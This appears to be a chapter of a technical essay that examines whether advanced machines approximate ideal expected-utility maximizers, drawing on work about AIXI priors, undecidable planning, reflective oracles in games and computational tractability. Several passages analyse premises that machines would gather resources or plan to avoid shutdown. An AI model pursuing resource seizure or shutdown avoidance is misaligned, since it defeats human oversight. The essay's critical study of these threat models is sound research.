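AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to programs before it observes anything, depends on the programming language. Suppose a different language shortens program C to 1 bit and lengthens A and B to 5 bits each. C then has 8/9 of the weight, and pressing right in the first round is worth only about 0.8 points over the ten rounds, while pressing left throughout is worth 5. The agent therefore always presses left. All three programs predict that left gives 0.5 points, so nothing the agent sees changes their weights. If B is true, the agent gets 5 points and never discovers that it could have had 10.

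Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some prior makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a tiny reward. They call such a prior dogmatic. Solomonoff induction does not have this problem, because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

These results have little to do with computability, and Leike and Hutter extend them to Bayesian agents in general. They also consider the programming languages behind their bad priors unnatural, though attempts to define a natural one have failed. Extra exploration can help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that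 explores everything will also try actions it expects to be disastrous, such as the right button in a world like C.

An AIXI with a prior that favours doing nothing would maximize expected reward and still gather no resources. Calling an agent "close to AIXI" in the utility-maximizer argument therefore does not specify how it will behave.

### Planning when the state is hidden

Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works may be unable to plan. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) studies agents that know the probabilities in their world but have only partial information about its current state. In the simplest case, the world has finitely many states and the agent sees nothing, so a plan is a list of actions. No algorithm can decide, for every such world, whether some plan of any length reaches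 the goal with a probability above a given threshold.

The proof treats the world as a probabilistic finite automaton, which *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) describes as an algorithm that has a fixed amount of memory, reads a string one symbol at a time and can flip coins. The agent's actions are the symbols, and reaching the goal means the automaton accepts the string. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) derives the result from the halting problem, even for a fixed threshold. The agent can pass the threshold by spelling out a given program's complete run, until it halts, enough times. If the program never halts, no plan passes.

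A machine can search through longer and longer plans. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains, it will eventually find a good enough plan if there is one, but if there is none, the search may never end. Several changes to the problem help:

- If the agent can see the state, planning takes only polynomial time in the number of states.
- If there is a deadline, the agent can compare all the plans that fit, since there are finitely many.
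- If the agent discounts later rewards, a program can find a plan within any chosen margin of the best. With rewards between 0 and 1 that count 1 per cent less at each step, comparing all plans for the first 459 steps gets within 1 per cent of the highest possible total.

Discounting doesn't make the threshold question decidable, as *Bisimulation Metrics for Weighted Automata* (2017) recounts, because the best plan may beat the threshold by an arbitrarily small amount. An agent that only needs a good plan doesn't have to answer that question. Without a deadline or discounting, even approximating the best success probability is undecidable. Computable searches can still be impractically slow, since with two actions there are about 10¹³⁸ plans of 459 steps.

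### An agent outside its world

A common objection to AIXI is that it is not part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to simulate the player. Nothing in AIXI's world can rewrite its policy. AIXI also cannot be one of its own hypotheses, because it is less computable than any environment it considers.

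AIXI also has unlimited computing power. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, which is hard to break because finding the prime factors of a large number takes a very long time. AIXI needs hardly any information beyond the public key to read the message, because it can do the remaining calculation instantly.

Premise 3 may hold even for an agent that does not regard itself as a machine and so has no obvious reason to protect one. Hutter expected a robot that maximizes reward to maintain itself, because damage lowers its reward. It only has to learn that some events lead to lower rewards. But events such as a flat battery can end the robot's operation before it has learned to avoid them, so he concluded that a robot needs some built-in ability to survive.

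Defenders of AIXI reply that it is a limiting case. Hutter argues that a formal theory is often a great step towards solving a problem, even when it is uncomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence, because no agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. It calls the uncomputability of AIXI and of this measure of intelligence "the big crux".

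An upper bound on reward limits what real machines can achieve, but it is much less useful for predicting what they will do. The program with a table of 459 actions scores within 1 per cent of AIXI and can do anything from step 460 onwards. Each prior also gives a different upper bound and ideal agent.

### Embedded and approximate versions

Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. Even in a very simple environment where the reward equals the agent's action, 0 or 1, there are sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter chose them as a worst case, so nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever act that way. If the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic computable environment,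 whatever actions it takes.

Wyeth and Hutter also review more ambitious designs. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy and plans only one step ahead. In the most extreme design, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is just a set of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this design captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. They prefer a version based on reflective oracles, which has an anytime algorithm but still assumes unlimited computing power.

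Real systems will use learned approximations. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what happens when an agent plans with one. A model can be accurate on average in training and still be badly wrong about rare environments or rarely tried actions. Because a planner looks for actions with high predicted reward, it tends to pick those whose reward the model overestimates.

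Suwandi shows that the extra prediction error in a particular environment can be of the order of κ × η × 2ᴷ:

- η is the average training error, measured as the extra bits the model needs to encode the world's responses in one episode.
- κ is the largest ratio between how often the agent's plan leads to a situation and how often that situation came up in training.
- K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment.

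An environment with K = 10 makes up about a thousandth of the training average, so the model's error there can be about a thousand times the average. If the agent also takes some action 100 times as often as in training, the two factors can multiply and turn a training error of a millionth of a bit into an error of about 0.1. Infinitely many computable environments reach errors of this order of magnitude.

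The effect on planning can be much milder. If total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the training error is again a millionth of a bit, the model misjudges a plan's value, averaged over environments, by at most about 0.006 plus the probability that the plan leads to a situation over 100 times as likely under the plan as in training. The error is therefore guaranteed to be small for plans that mostly stay in familiar situations.

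Suwandi applies this to a safety design in which a pessimistic agent hands control to a mentor, depending on how much reward it expects. An agent with an approximate model can misjudge when to hand over control, so Suwandi calculates a cautious threshold that ensures it makes every handover the ideal agent would make.

### What premise 4 can still claim

AIXI is uncomputable because it considers every program. A machine can instead consider a limited set of computable worlds and either discount the future or plan up to a deadline. It can then, in principle, get within any chosen margin of the plan that is best by its own beliefs. Omohundro's formula for the rational action covers N moments of time, so it describes a planner with a deadline. The theorems about AIXI and hidden states therefore don't refute premise 4 if the premise is only that a machine comes close to maximizing expected utility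 under its own beliefs.

Leike and Hutter's results on priors count heavily against a stronger version of the premise, that all sufficiently capable machines approach the same ideal agent and so AIXI's behaviour predicts theirs. Predicting what a near-maximizer will do also requires knowing which worlds it considers and how much weight it gives them, and in a trained system both depend on the training.

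Suwandi's bounds give the weakest guarantees for a machine's estimates in situations that were rare or absent in its training. Plans to seize resources or avoid shutdown would probably lead the machine into such situations, a difficulty that neither Suwandi nor Omohundro discusses. It might then overlook a plan that would work or attempt one that is bound to fail. Premise 3 could still be right about what the machine has reason to do, but near-optimal planning in familiar situations would not show that such plans will succeed.

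## When computable agents must predict one another

AIXI treats everything outside itself as a single environment. If that environment contains other agents of similar ability, a machine has to predict agents that are trying to predict it. Programs then face limits that faster hardware does not remove, even in games with simple rules.

### A game that no program can always win

In 1957 the computer scientist Michael Rabin described a game in which one player has a winning strategy that no program can follow. Velupillai regards this as the most convincing example of how to make economic theory algorithmic.

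The game uses an endless list of whole numbers, of a kind that the logician Emil Post had introduced in 1944. In one version, a program builds the list by numbering all programs from 1 upwards and running them in parallel. When program e first prints a number greater than 2ᵉ, that number joins the list. Ann and Ben then play as follows:

1. Ann names a whole number i.
2. Ben hears i and names a whole number j.
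3. Ann hears j and names a whole number k. She wins if the kth number on the list is i + j, and otherwise Ben wins.

Ben is certain to win if i + j is not on the list. Such a j always exists because the list is sparse. Program e adds at most one number, which must be above 2ᵉ, so the list contains at most 19 of the first 2²⁰ (about a million) whole numbers.

Suppose a program could always find a winning j. A second program could then run it for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print i + j each time. This second program has some number e, and its output grows without limit, so it eventually prints a number above 2ᵉ. That number joins the list, so the supposedly winning j loses.

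Building the list up to its kth number is an easy way to check who has won a game. For each i, there is a winning reply that some program could simply print. But no single program can supply a winning reply to every i, because Ben has no general way to confirm that a number will never appear on the list.

Ben can do almost as well by choosing at random. If i is at most 1,000, he can pick i + j at random from the numbers between i and 2²⁰, and his chance of losing is below one in 50,000. In this version of the game, a program that can toss coins can make the chance of losing as small as Ben likes by widening the range.

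### Prediction and contradiction

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each leaves the choice to a program that can read the other's program. If Ann's program always predicts Ben's choice and copies it, the coins match. If Ben's program always predicts Ann's choice and reverses it, they differ. The coins cannot both match and differ, so at least one of the programs must sometimes fail.

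The most obvious programs would never finish, because Ann's would run Ben's to see what it will do, Ben's would run Ann's, and so on. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes this problem. Prediction in one direction is still possible. If Ann's program stops simulating Ben's after a minute and shows heads, Ben's program can run Ann's for that minute and then show tails. Two programs that always cooperate are also easy to predict.

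The economist Ken Binmore used this kind of reasoning in 1987 against the idea of a perfectly rational player. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) explains that Binmore treated a player as a procedure that reads a description of the opponent's procedure and then chooses an action. A perfectly rational procedure would choose a best response to every opposing procedure, which is impossible in matching pennies. Suppose Ann wins if the two pennies match. Whatever procedure she uses, Ben's could work out how likely hers is to show heads against it, and then show the side that hers is less likely to show. Ann then wins at most half the time, although Ben's choice is fixed and she would always win by matching it.

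The problem also arises outside games of pure conflict. If Ann and another driver must choose the same side of the road, the other driver's procedure could still predict Ann's choice and pick the opposite side. David Canning showed in 1992 that many games have an optimal procedure if the opponents come from a suitably restricted set. But when a game has several equilibria, the choice of set also determines which one the players reach.

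Binmore's argument is strong against a definition of rationality that requires an agent to respond correctly to every opponent. But that definition assumes logical omniscience, as does the demand that an agent always guess correctly whether a program stops. Maximizing expected utility according to the agent's own probabilities does not require logical omniscience.

### Best responses that no program can play

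Even a program that is given its opponent's code may be unable to respond optimally. In a repeated game, the players play the same game over many rounds, and a strategy chooses each move based on the history so far. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that in a large class of these games, some computable strategies have best responses, but none that are computable.

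The prisoner's dilemma is in this class. Suppose that both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets 0. The problem is easiest to see without discounting, when a player's score is the long-run average per round. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, combine threats of punishment with questions about programs. A simple strategy of this type for Ben works as follows:

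1. Ben's program starts by cooperating. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are test rounds, and Ann must cooperate in all the others.
2. In round 2ᵐ, Ann's move answers a question about program m: if it stops when run on its own text, does it output 0? Cooperating means yes, and defecting means no.
3. Ben's program keeps running the programs it has asked about. If one of them stops and shows that Ann's answer was wrong, Ben's program defects forever. It does the same if Ann defects outside a test round.

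If program m never stops, either answer is safe. A player who always answered correctly would average 3 points, because the test rounds become too rare to affect the average. But no program can always answer correctly. Given any program for Ann, someone can write another that takes a number m, plays out the game up to round 2ᵐ, and outputs something that contradicts Ann's answer about program m. When this program runs on its own number, it stops, and its output makes Ann's answer about it wrong. From then on she gets at most 1 point per round, so her long-run average is at most 1.

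In this example, no program comes close to the best response. Dargaj and Simonsen report that Fortnow and Whang had already proved the same for the undiscounted prisoner's dilemma, using an opposing strategy that runs in polynomial time.

Discounting makes near-best responses computable, as it does near-best plans. Before each move, Ann's program can in principle try every sequence of moves against Ben's program, up to the point where later rounds hardly count, and play the first move of the best sequence. Nachbar notes more generally that if a player's beliefs about the opponent are computable, then for any chosen margin, some program stays within that margin of the best response. Zame and Nachbar's theorem, which concerns discounted games, therefore rules out only exact best responses.

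According to Dargaj and Simonsen, the theorem covers games that resemble the prisoner's dilemma, in that two rational players get less than they would if someone forced both to act irrationally. For undiscounted two-player games, they found exactly when a player has a computable best response to every computable opposing strategy. This holds if the game never gives the player more than their minmax payoff, which is what they can get if they know the opponent's move in advance but the opponent picks the worst move for them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, Ann's program can run Ben's and play whatever beats its next move. If the game can give a player more than their minmax payoff, some computable opposing strategy has a best response but no computable one.

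Using a strategy like Ben's can be rational, even though asking about programs looks artificial and a real opponent might seem to have no reason to do it. Zame and Nachbar's strategies form equilibria in which each player responds optimally to the other after every possible history, although no program could play the other side of the equilibrium.

### The grain of truth problem

An agent usually has to learn its opponent's strategy from experience. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using and updates these probabilities after each round. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if such players respond optimally to their beliefs, and those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is a best response to the others. Beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives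 positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using.

Predicting the other player is difficult because it is also a Bayesian, whose strategy depends on a similar set of hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which each player's hypotheses include the other's strategy. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these is also to cooperate for a while and then defect forever, so it belongs to the same set. This fails if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. The best response might then be to cooperate again after a defection, and no strategy in the set does that.

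Nachbar shows what can go wrong when a player's hypotheses leave out the opponent's true strategy. In repeated matching pennies, Ann and Ben each believe that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin. Suppose both show heads in round 1. Ann now leans towards "always heads" and shows heads again, while Ben, who wins when the coins differ, makes the same inference and switches to tails. Ann has now seen both heads and tails, so only the fair-coin hypothesis remains. Every choice seems equally good to her. If she keeps showing heads, Ben keeps showing tails and wins every round. After 20 more losses, Ann must believe that an event with about a one-in-a-million chance has happened, because she has no other explanation.

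Adding more hypotheses does not solve the problem. For any deterministic strategy Ann uses in matching pennies, Ben can use a trivial variant that computes her next move and shows the opposite, so Ann loses every round. If she could learn to predict this variant, she would abandon her strategy, so her strategy cannot be a best response to beliefs that let her learn to predict the variant. Nachbar extends this argument to many games and to any set of strategies that is "neutral". Roughly, a neutral set treats both players alike, includes trivial variants of each strategy, and includes a deterministic version of each strategy that randomizes. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no neutral set both contains the players' best responses and lets them learn to predict every strategy in it.

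The set of all computable strategies is neutral. If Ann gives each of them positive probability, her beliefs are uncomputable, and in games like matching pennies no program can stay close to her best response. A program can do so if her beliefs are computable, but then she gives zero probability to some computable strategies she could face. Nachbar concludes that "some degree of naiveté is unavoidable."

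### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a larger set of strategies. Their agents are programs that can toss coins and consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about such programs. A question consists of a program T, an input and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle must follow two rules:

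- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. These cases arise when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, and can also arise when T might never stop.

Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. Now suppose the oracle answers yes with probability q, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes, which contradicts q being below 1/2. If q is above 1/2, the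 same argument works in reverse. But if q is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used fixed-point arguments related to Brouwer's theorem to prove that one oracle can do this for all programs at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later did the same.

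An agent uses the oracle to choose between two actions, a and b, with values between 0 and 1. It builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of a − value of b + 1) / 2,

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If a is better, the oracle answers yes, and if b is better, it answers no. If they tie, the oracle may choose at random, and either action is optimal.

In matching pennies, suppose Ben shows heads with probability 0.6. Heads is then worth 0.6 to Ann and tails 0.4, so her program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, and the oracle's answer leads her to show heads. But if Ann is certain to show heads, Ben should always show tails, which contradicts the assumed 0.6. The only consistent solution is for both players to show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

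The resulting set contains every computable strategy. It also contains best responses to beliefs that give positive probability to everything in the set, so Bayesian agents can include each other among their hypotheses. This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the set is not neutral. As Wyeth and colleagues explain, some of its randomizing strategies have no deterministic version in the set. In round t, one of these strategies queries the oracle to predict what the tth program will do, then does the opposite. If that program is deterministic, the two always differ in round t.

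The solution is delicate because it depends on exact ties. In *Impossibility of predicting* (2012), Foster and Young prove that in some very simple games, players who are unsure of each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. If a small random amount is added to each payoff in matching pennies, heads and tails almost never have exactly the same value, so a rational player has no reason to randomize. But if neither player randomizes, they cannot both predict each other and both play well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their agents consider only countably many games, which excludes arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can adjust the agents' estimates until the two actions tie exactly.

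### From an oracle to a program

No program can be a reflective oracle. If one could calculate the oracle's answers accurately enough, another program could use it to calculate the answer about itself, and then do the opposite without any randomness. But Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm works in stages:

1. At stage k, it assigns a trial probability of answering yes to each of the first k questions, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ.
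2. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the trial answers break the rules.
3. If they don't, it moves on to the next stage, where it refines the answers and adds a question. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries other answers at an earlier stage.

Each stage has only finitely many combinations to try, so the algorithm eventually stops going back to it, and the answers converge. As usual with limit computability, nothing indicates when they have converged.

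Wyeth and colleagues extended the oracle to more than two possible outputs and showed that a limit-computable one still exists. They also filled a gap in the earlier work by constructing beliefs that meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In a known repeated game, Bayesian agents with these beliefs eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium.

If the agents don't know which game they are playing, they may never learn to play well. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies with dogmatic priors, which make every deviation from a fixed plan seem disastrous. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Ben always shows heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. Thompson sampling provides enough exploration to avoid this. Wyeth and colleagues state the main result, which is that some limit-computable strategies using Thompson sampling work for every computable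 game with several players. For any chosen margin, the probability that a given player is within that margin of a best response approaches 1.

This result is limited because a real machine must move before its calculation has settled, and the theorem doesn't establish how well it would then play. All the agents must also use the same oracle. Suppose that two drivers each choose whichever side the oracle predicts for the other. One reflective oracle can answer "left" for both of them, and another can answer "right". If each driver consults a different one of these oracles, they crash. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

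### Claims about several advanced AIs

Some predictions about groups of AI systems rely on the idealizations in these theorems. Two systems that can read each other's code cannot always predict each other if each has reason to contradict the other's prediction. Predicting that competing systems will settle into a Nash equilibrium requires assuming that their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Predicting which equilibrium they will reach also requires assuming that they have something that serves as a shared oracle. Copies of one model might have this, since the same training could give them the same conventions, but there is less reason to expect it of systems from rival developers.

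Premises 1 to 3 mostly do not need these idealizations, although neither Nachbar nor Wyeth and colleagues discuss the premises. For premise 1, a rival can run a money pump after noticing a cycle in the agent's preferences, without predicting everything the agent will do. But Ann's losses to Ben show that coherence alone does not protect an agent from a better predictor. Any deterministic program that plays matching pennies has an opponent that beats it every round, so a program needs a source of randomness to be safe.

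Premise 2 concerns how an agent's choices relate to its own beliefs and values. Other agents are part of the uncertain world, and the agent can maximize expected utility even if its beliefs about them are wrong. Premise 3 doesn't require an equilibrium either. A machine can have reason to gather resources without knowing exactly how its rivals will respond, but its expectations could change its decision. If it expects them to retaliate, for example, it may do better to share the resources or wait.

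## What limited computing time does to expected-utility choice

An agent that treats its rivals as part of an uncertain world still has to find a good plan before it must act. Uncomputability is seldom the obstacle, since a program can always find the best option in a finite list if the expected utilities are fractions. But when an agent faces many decisions at once, the list contains every combination of choices. A hundred yes-or-no decisions make 2¹⁰⁰ combined plans, far too many to check one by one, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more decisions in the same time. This limit probably matters more to real machines than any uncomputable maximum, because it applies even to ordinary choices with finitely many options and known payoffs.

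### A knapsack with ten items

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, give a small example. A hiker can carry a total weight of 265 and wants the most valuable selection from ten items:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

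There are 1,024 possible selections. The best is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375.

A greedy method packs the items in order of value per unit of weight, which is their order in the table. It takes items 1 to 5, worth 322, or 86 per cent of the best value. This leaves 42 units of weight, one too few for item 9. A more careful method runs the greedy method once for each item, packing that item first. The run that starts with item 7 adds items 1 to 4 and reaches 367, or 98 per cent of the best value. This method takes only ten greedy runs for ten items and would take a hundred for a hundred items, when checking every selection would be infeasible.

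This is a case of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

### The case against Savage's axioms

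Bossaerts and colleagues argue that intractability makes Savage's axioms implausible for people and machines alike. The first axiom requires an agent to rank all the acts open to it, and in the theory the agent then chooses one ranked highest. Many economic decisions contain a knapsack problem or something equally hard, so an agent that always chose this way would have to solve NP-hard problems quickly. As with uncomputable choices, the as-if reading doesn't avoid this problem, because the agent must still make the choices.

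Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which people had up to five minutes to solve knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items. The experimenters graded each problem by how many items a program must fix before greedy filling finds the best selection. About 77 per cent of participants solved the problems where that number was zero, and about 7 per cent solved those where it was four. Participants put more effort into the harder problems but still did worse on them. Bossaerts (2026) reviews two decades of such research in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* and adds that people do not seem to decide in advance how much effort a hard problem deserves.

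A computer solves a 12-item knapsack problem immediately, so the human results are weak evidence about machines. The theoretical argument also conflates comparing two options with finding the best one. Savage's first axiom requires only that any two acts can be compared consistently. A program that adds up values can compare any two packed bags immediately, so a very short utility function ranks all 1,024 subsets of ten goods without storing the ranking. Bossaerts and colleagues say that ranking these subsets could take 102,247,563 comparisons, but that figure is the number of ways to rank ten things with ties allowed. Comparing every pair of subsets takes 523,776 comparisons, and finding the best subset takes 1,023. Finding the best subset becomes intractable as the number of items grows.

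Their point about beliefs is harder to answer. They report that calculating probabilities from evidence, even approximately, is NP-hard in general. If so, a machine may be unable to compare even two acts in a way that takes account of everything it has observed. This affects premise 2 outside the casino, where it needs Savage's theorem or a similar result.

Bossaerts and colleagues also argue that Bayesian learning is a poor way to reduce uncertainty that comes from complexity. In the hiker's problem, 82 selections leave no room in the bag for another item. If each is equally likely to come up, an agent that draws them at random needs about 245 draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the best one (their figure is about 400), whereas listing them all takes 82 steps. This is a good reason not to search at random, but Savage's theory does not require random search.

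### Camara's model of many simultaneous decisions

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara makes the objection more exact by asking which utility functions an agent can have if it satisfies the expected-utility axioms and must also choose in a reasonable time.

The agent makes n decisions at once. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), an earlier version of the work, uses the example of an insurer that must accept or reject a contract with each of n clients. The payments all depend on the same uncertain events, such as how bad the summer's wildfires are, and the insurer cares about its total profit. Unlike the hiker, who has a weight limit, the insurer may accept any combination of contracts.

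In the 2021 version, each decision offers a short list of gambles, and each gamble yields a number between 0 and 1. Camara imposes two conditions:

- Rationality: from every menu, the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, for some continuous utility function of all n results together. This is the as-if reading.
- Tractability: a Turing machine can make the agent's choices in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. A menu of 100 decisions with two gambles each lists only 200 gambles, although they combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways.

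Tractability restricts how an agent chooses across all menus, but it does not restrict choice from a single menu or any finite collection of menus, because a program can store the best answers. The result therefore rules out a single algorithm that handles every case, as many of the uncomputability theorems do.

The first theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, which 88 per cent of the theorists in a 2018 poll believed. It also assumes symmetry, meaning that the agent doesn't care which decision produced which result, as when every result is an amount of money. An agent that meets all these conditions must have a utility function that is a sum of separate terms:

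u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + ... + uₙ(xₙ).

With such a function, an agent loses nothing by making each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. Camara's theorem implies that the choices of a rational, tractable and symmetric agent are indistinguishable from those of a narrow bracketer.

This restriction is severe because, for an insurer that cares only about total profit, utility is a sum of separate terms only if the insurer is indifferent to risk. An insurer that would give up some average profit to avoid a ruinous summer cannot maximize its expected utility on every menu in polynomial time.

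### Why interacting decisions are hard

The proof turns a problem known to be hard into a choice among gambles. Suppose a building has n light switches. Each person has two wishes, such as "switch 1 on" and "switch 4 off", and is content if at least one comes true. Finding the combination of switch settings that makes the most people content is NP-hard.

One of these people is picked at random. For each switch, the agent chooses between an "on" gamble, which pays 1 if that person wanted the switch on, and an "off" gamble, which pays 1 if that person wanted it off. The agent's utility is 1 if at least one of its gambles pays and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the share of people who are content, so a program that always maximized expected utility would also solve the switch problem. Camara shows that some version of this construction works for every symmetric utility function that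 is not a sum.

The difficulty lies in finding the exact maximum. Setting each switch by a coin toss leaves three quarters of the people content on average, because a person with wishes about two different switches is disappointed only if both wishes fail, which happens a quarter of the time.

### The utility functions that remain

Many decisions are not symmetric. To cover these, Camara draws a graph with a dot for each decision and a line between two decisions if the agent cannot value their results separately. In a second theorem, which needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Camara proves that a rational and tractable agent's graph must stay sparse as decisions are added. Sparseness is measured by the graph's Hadwiger number, which is the largest number of dots, each linked to every other, that can be left after deleting dots and lines and merging linked dots. This number can grow no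 faster than the logarithm of n, the number of decisions.

Two kinds of utility function pass this test. In one, decisions interact only within small groups, such as a shopper's choices of breakfast foods or of cleaning products. In the other, many decisions depend on one central decision. Camara's example is a person choosing where to live and what to own. Snow boots and petrol have little to do with each other, but the value of each depends on the city. The person can work out the best purchases for each city, item by item, and then compare the cities. With ten cities and 30 items to buy or not, this takes 600 evaluations, while checking every combination takes about 11 billion.

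Camara calls this family of methods dynamic choice bracketing and proves that it can maximize in polynomial time any utility function whose graph is sparse enough, though the program may need some advance information that depends only on the number of decisions. Any nonlinear function of a total fails the sparsity requirement because it links every decision to every other.

The positive result also requires that the agent can combine its options freely. Packing is NP-hard even though the hiker's utility is just a sum of values, because each item leaves less weight for the others. Real agents nearly always have limits of this kind on money, time or energy, so the range of utility functions they can maximize exactly is even narrower than Camara's theorems suggest.

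### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent whose true objective fails the test can either keep to the expected-utility axioms and maximize a different, easier function, or pursue its true objective by methods that break the axioms. Camara proves that the first option can be disastrous.

In an adaptation of the game in the proof, one roll of a 100-sided die settles 98 decisions. In decision i, the agent chooses between a ticket that pays 1 if the die shows i and a ticket that pays 1 if it shows 99 or 100. The agent wants to maximize the expected square root of its total winnings.

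- A narrow bracketer compares a 1 per cent chance with a 2 per cent chance and takes the second ticket every time. It wins 98 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, for a score of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2.
- A greedy agent goes through the decisions in order. Each time it picks the ticket that adds most to those it already holds, and ignores the decisions still to come. It starts with a ticket for 99 or 100. Another of these would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while a ticket for the number 2 adds 0.01. It therefore takes single-number tickets from then on, and scores 0.02 + 97 × 0.01 = 0.99, the highest score possible.

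With 9,998 decisions and a 10,000-sided die, the bracketer gets only 2 per cent of the best score. Camara's theorem says that this happens to every tractable agent that satisfies the axioms, if its objective is the square root of a total or one of many similar functions. As the number of decisions grows, the share of the best score that such an agent can guarantee falls towards zero. A sparse graph always contains a large set of decisions with no lines between them, and a suitable menu can exploit the agent there. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best score on every menu. (The theorem assumes slightly more than P ≠ NP.)

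The greedy agent looks irrational to an observer because its earlier decisions take absolute priority over later ones. This violates the continuity axiom, and no continuous utility function explains its choices. Camara also describes an agent that computes both a bracketed choice and a greedy one and keeps whichever scores higher. This agent never does worse than the bracketer, but no single utility function explains its choices.

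This is a problem for premise 2, that an agent nobody can exploit chooses as if it maximized expected utility. Suppose an agent uses the greedy method only for long menus, and compares any two listed options directly by its real objective. A rival cannot exploit it with a series of swaps, because it never accepts a swap that lowers its score. Its choices from long menus still violate the axioms. But the agent still pursues its objective, and it gets more of what it wants than a rational agent with the same computing time could guarantee. Camara's result therefore counts against describing advanced machines as exact maximizers of some utility function, but gives some support to premise 4, which requires only a good approximation. Camara does not discuss AI, so both inferences go beyond the paper.

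### Worst cases and ordinary ones

NP-hardness, like the PPAD-hardness of computing market prices, describes the worst cases in a class of problems. A defender of the utility-maximizer argument can reply that a machine may never encounter those cases, or may still choose almost optimally when it does.

Camara (2023), in *Tractable Choice*, answers with the example of an algorithm that solves 99 per cent of problems in a minute and needs a year for the rest. An agent can run it for a minute and, if no answer has appeared, settle for something worse. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. This argument successfully defends the theorem, but the example also largely supports premise 4, since a machine that finds the best plan 99 per cent of the time will usually behave as the ideal agent would.

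How often real problems are easy is an open question. Bossaerts and colleagues report that for several famous NP-hard problems, including the knapsack problem, the hardest cases tend to fall within a narrow range of certain parameters. They add that little is known about which cases people face in everyday life, and that many of the real-world cases studied so far have been hard.

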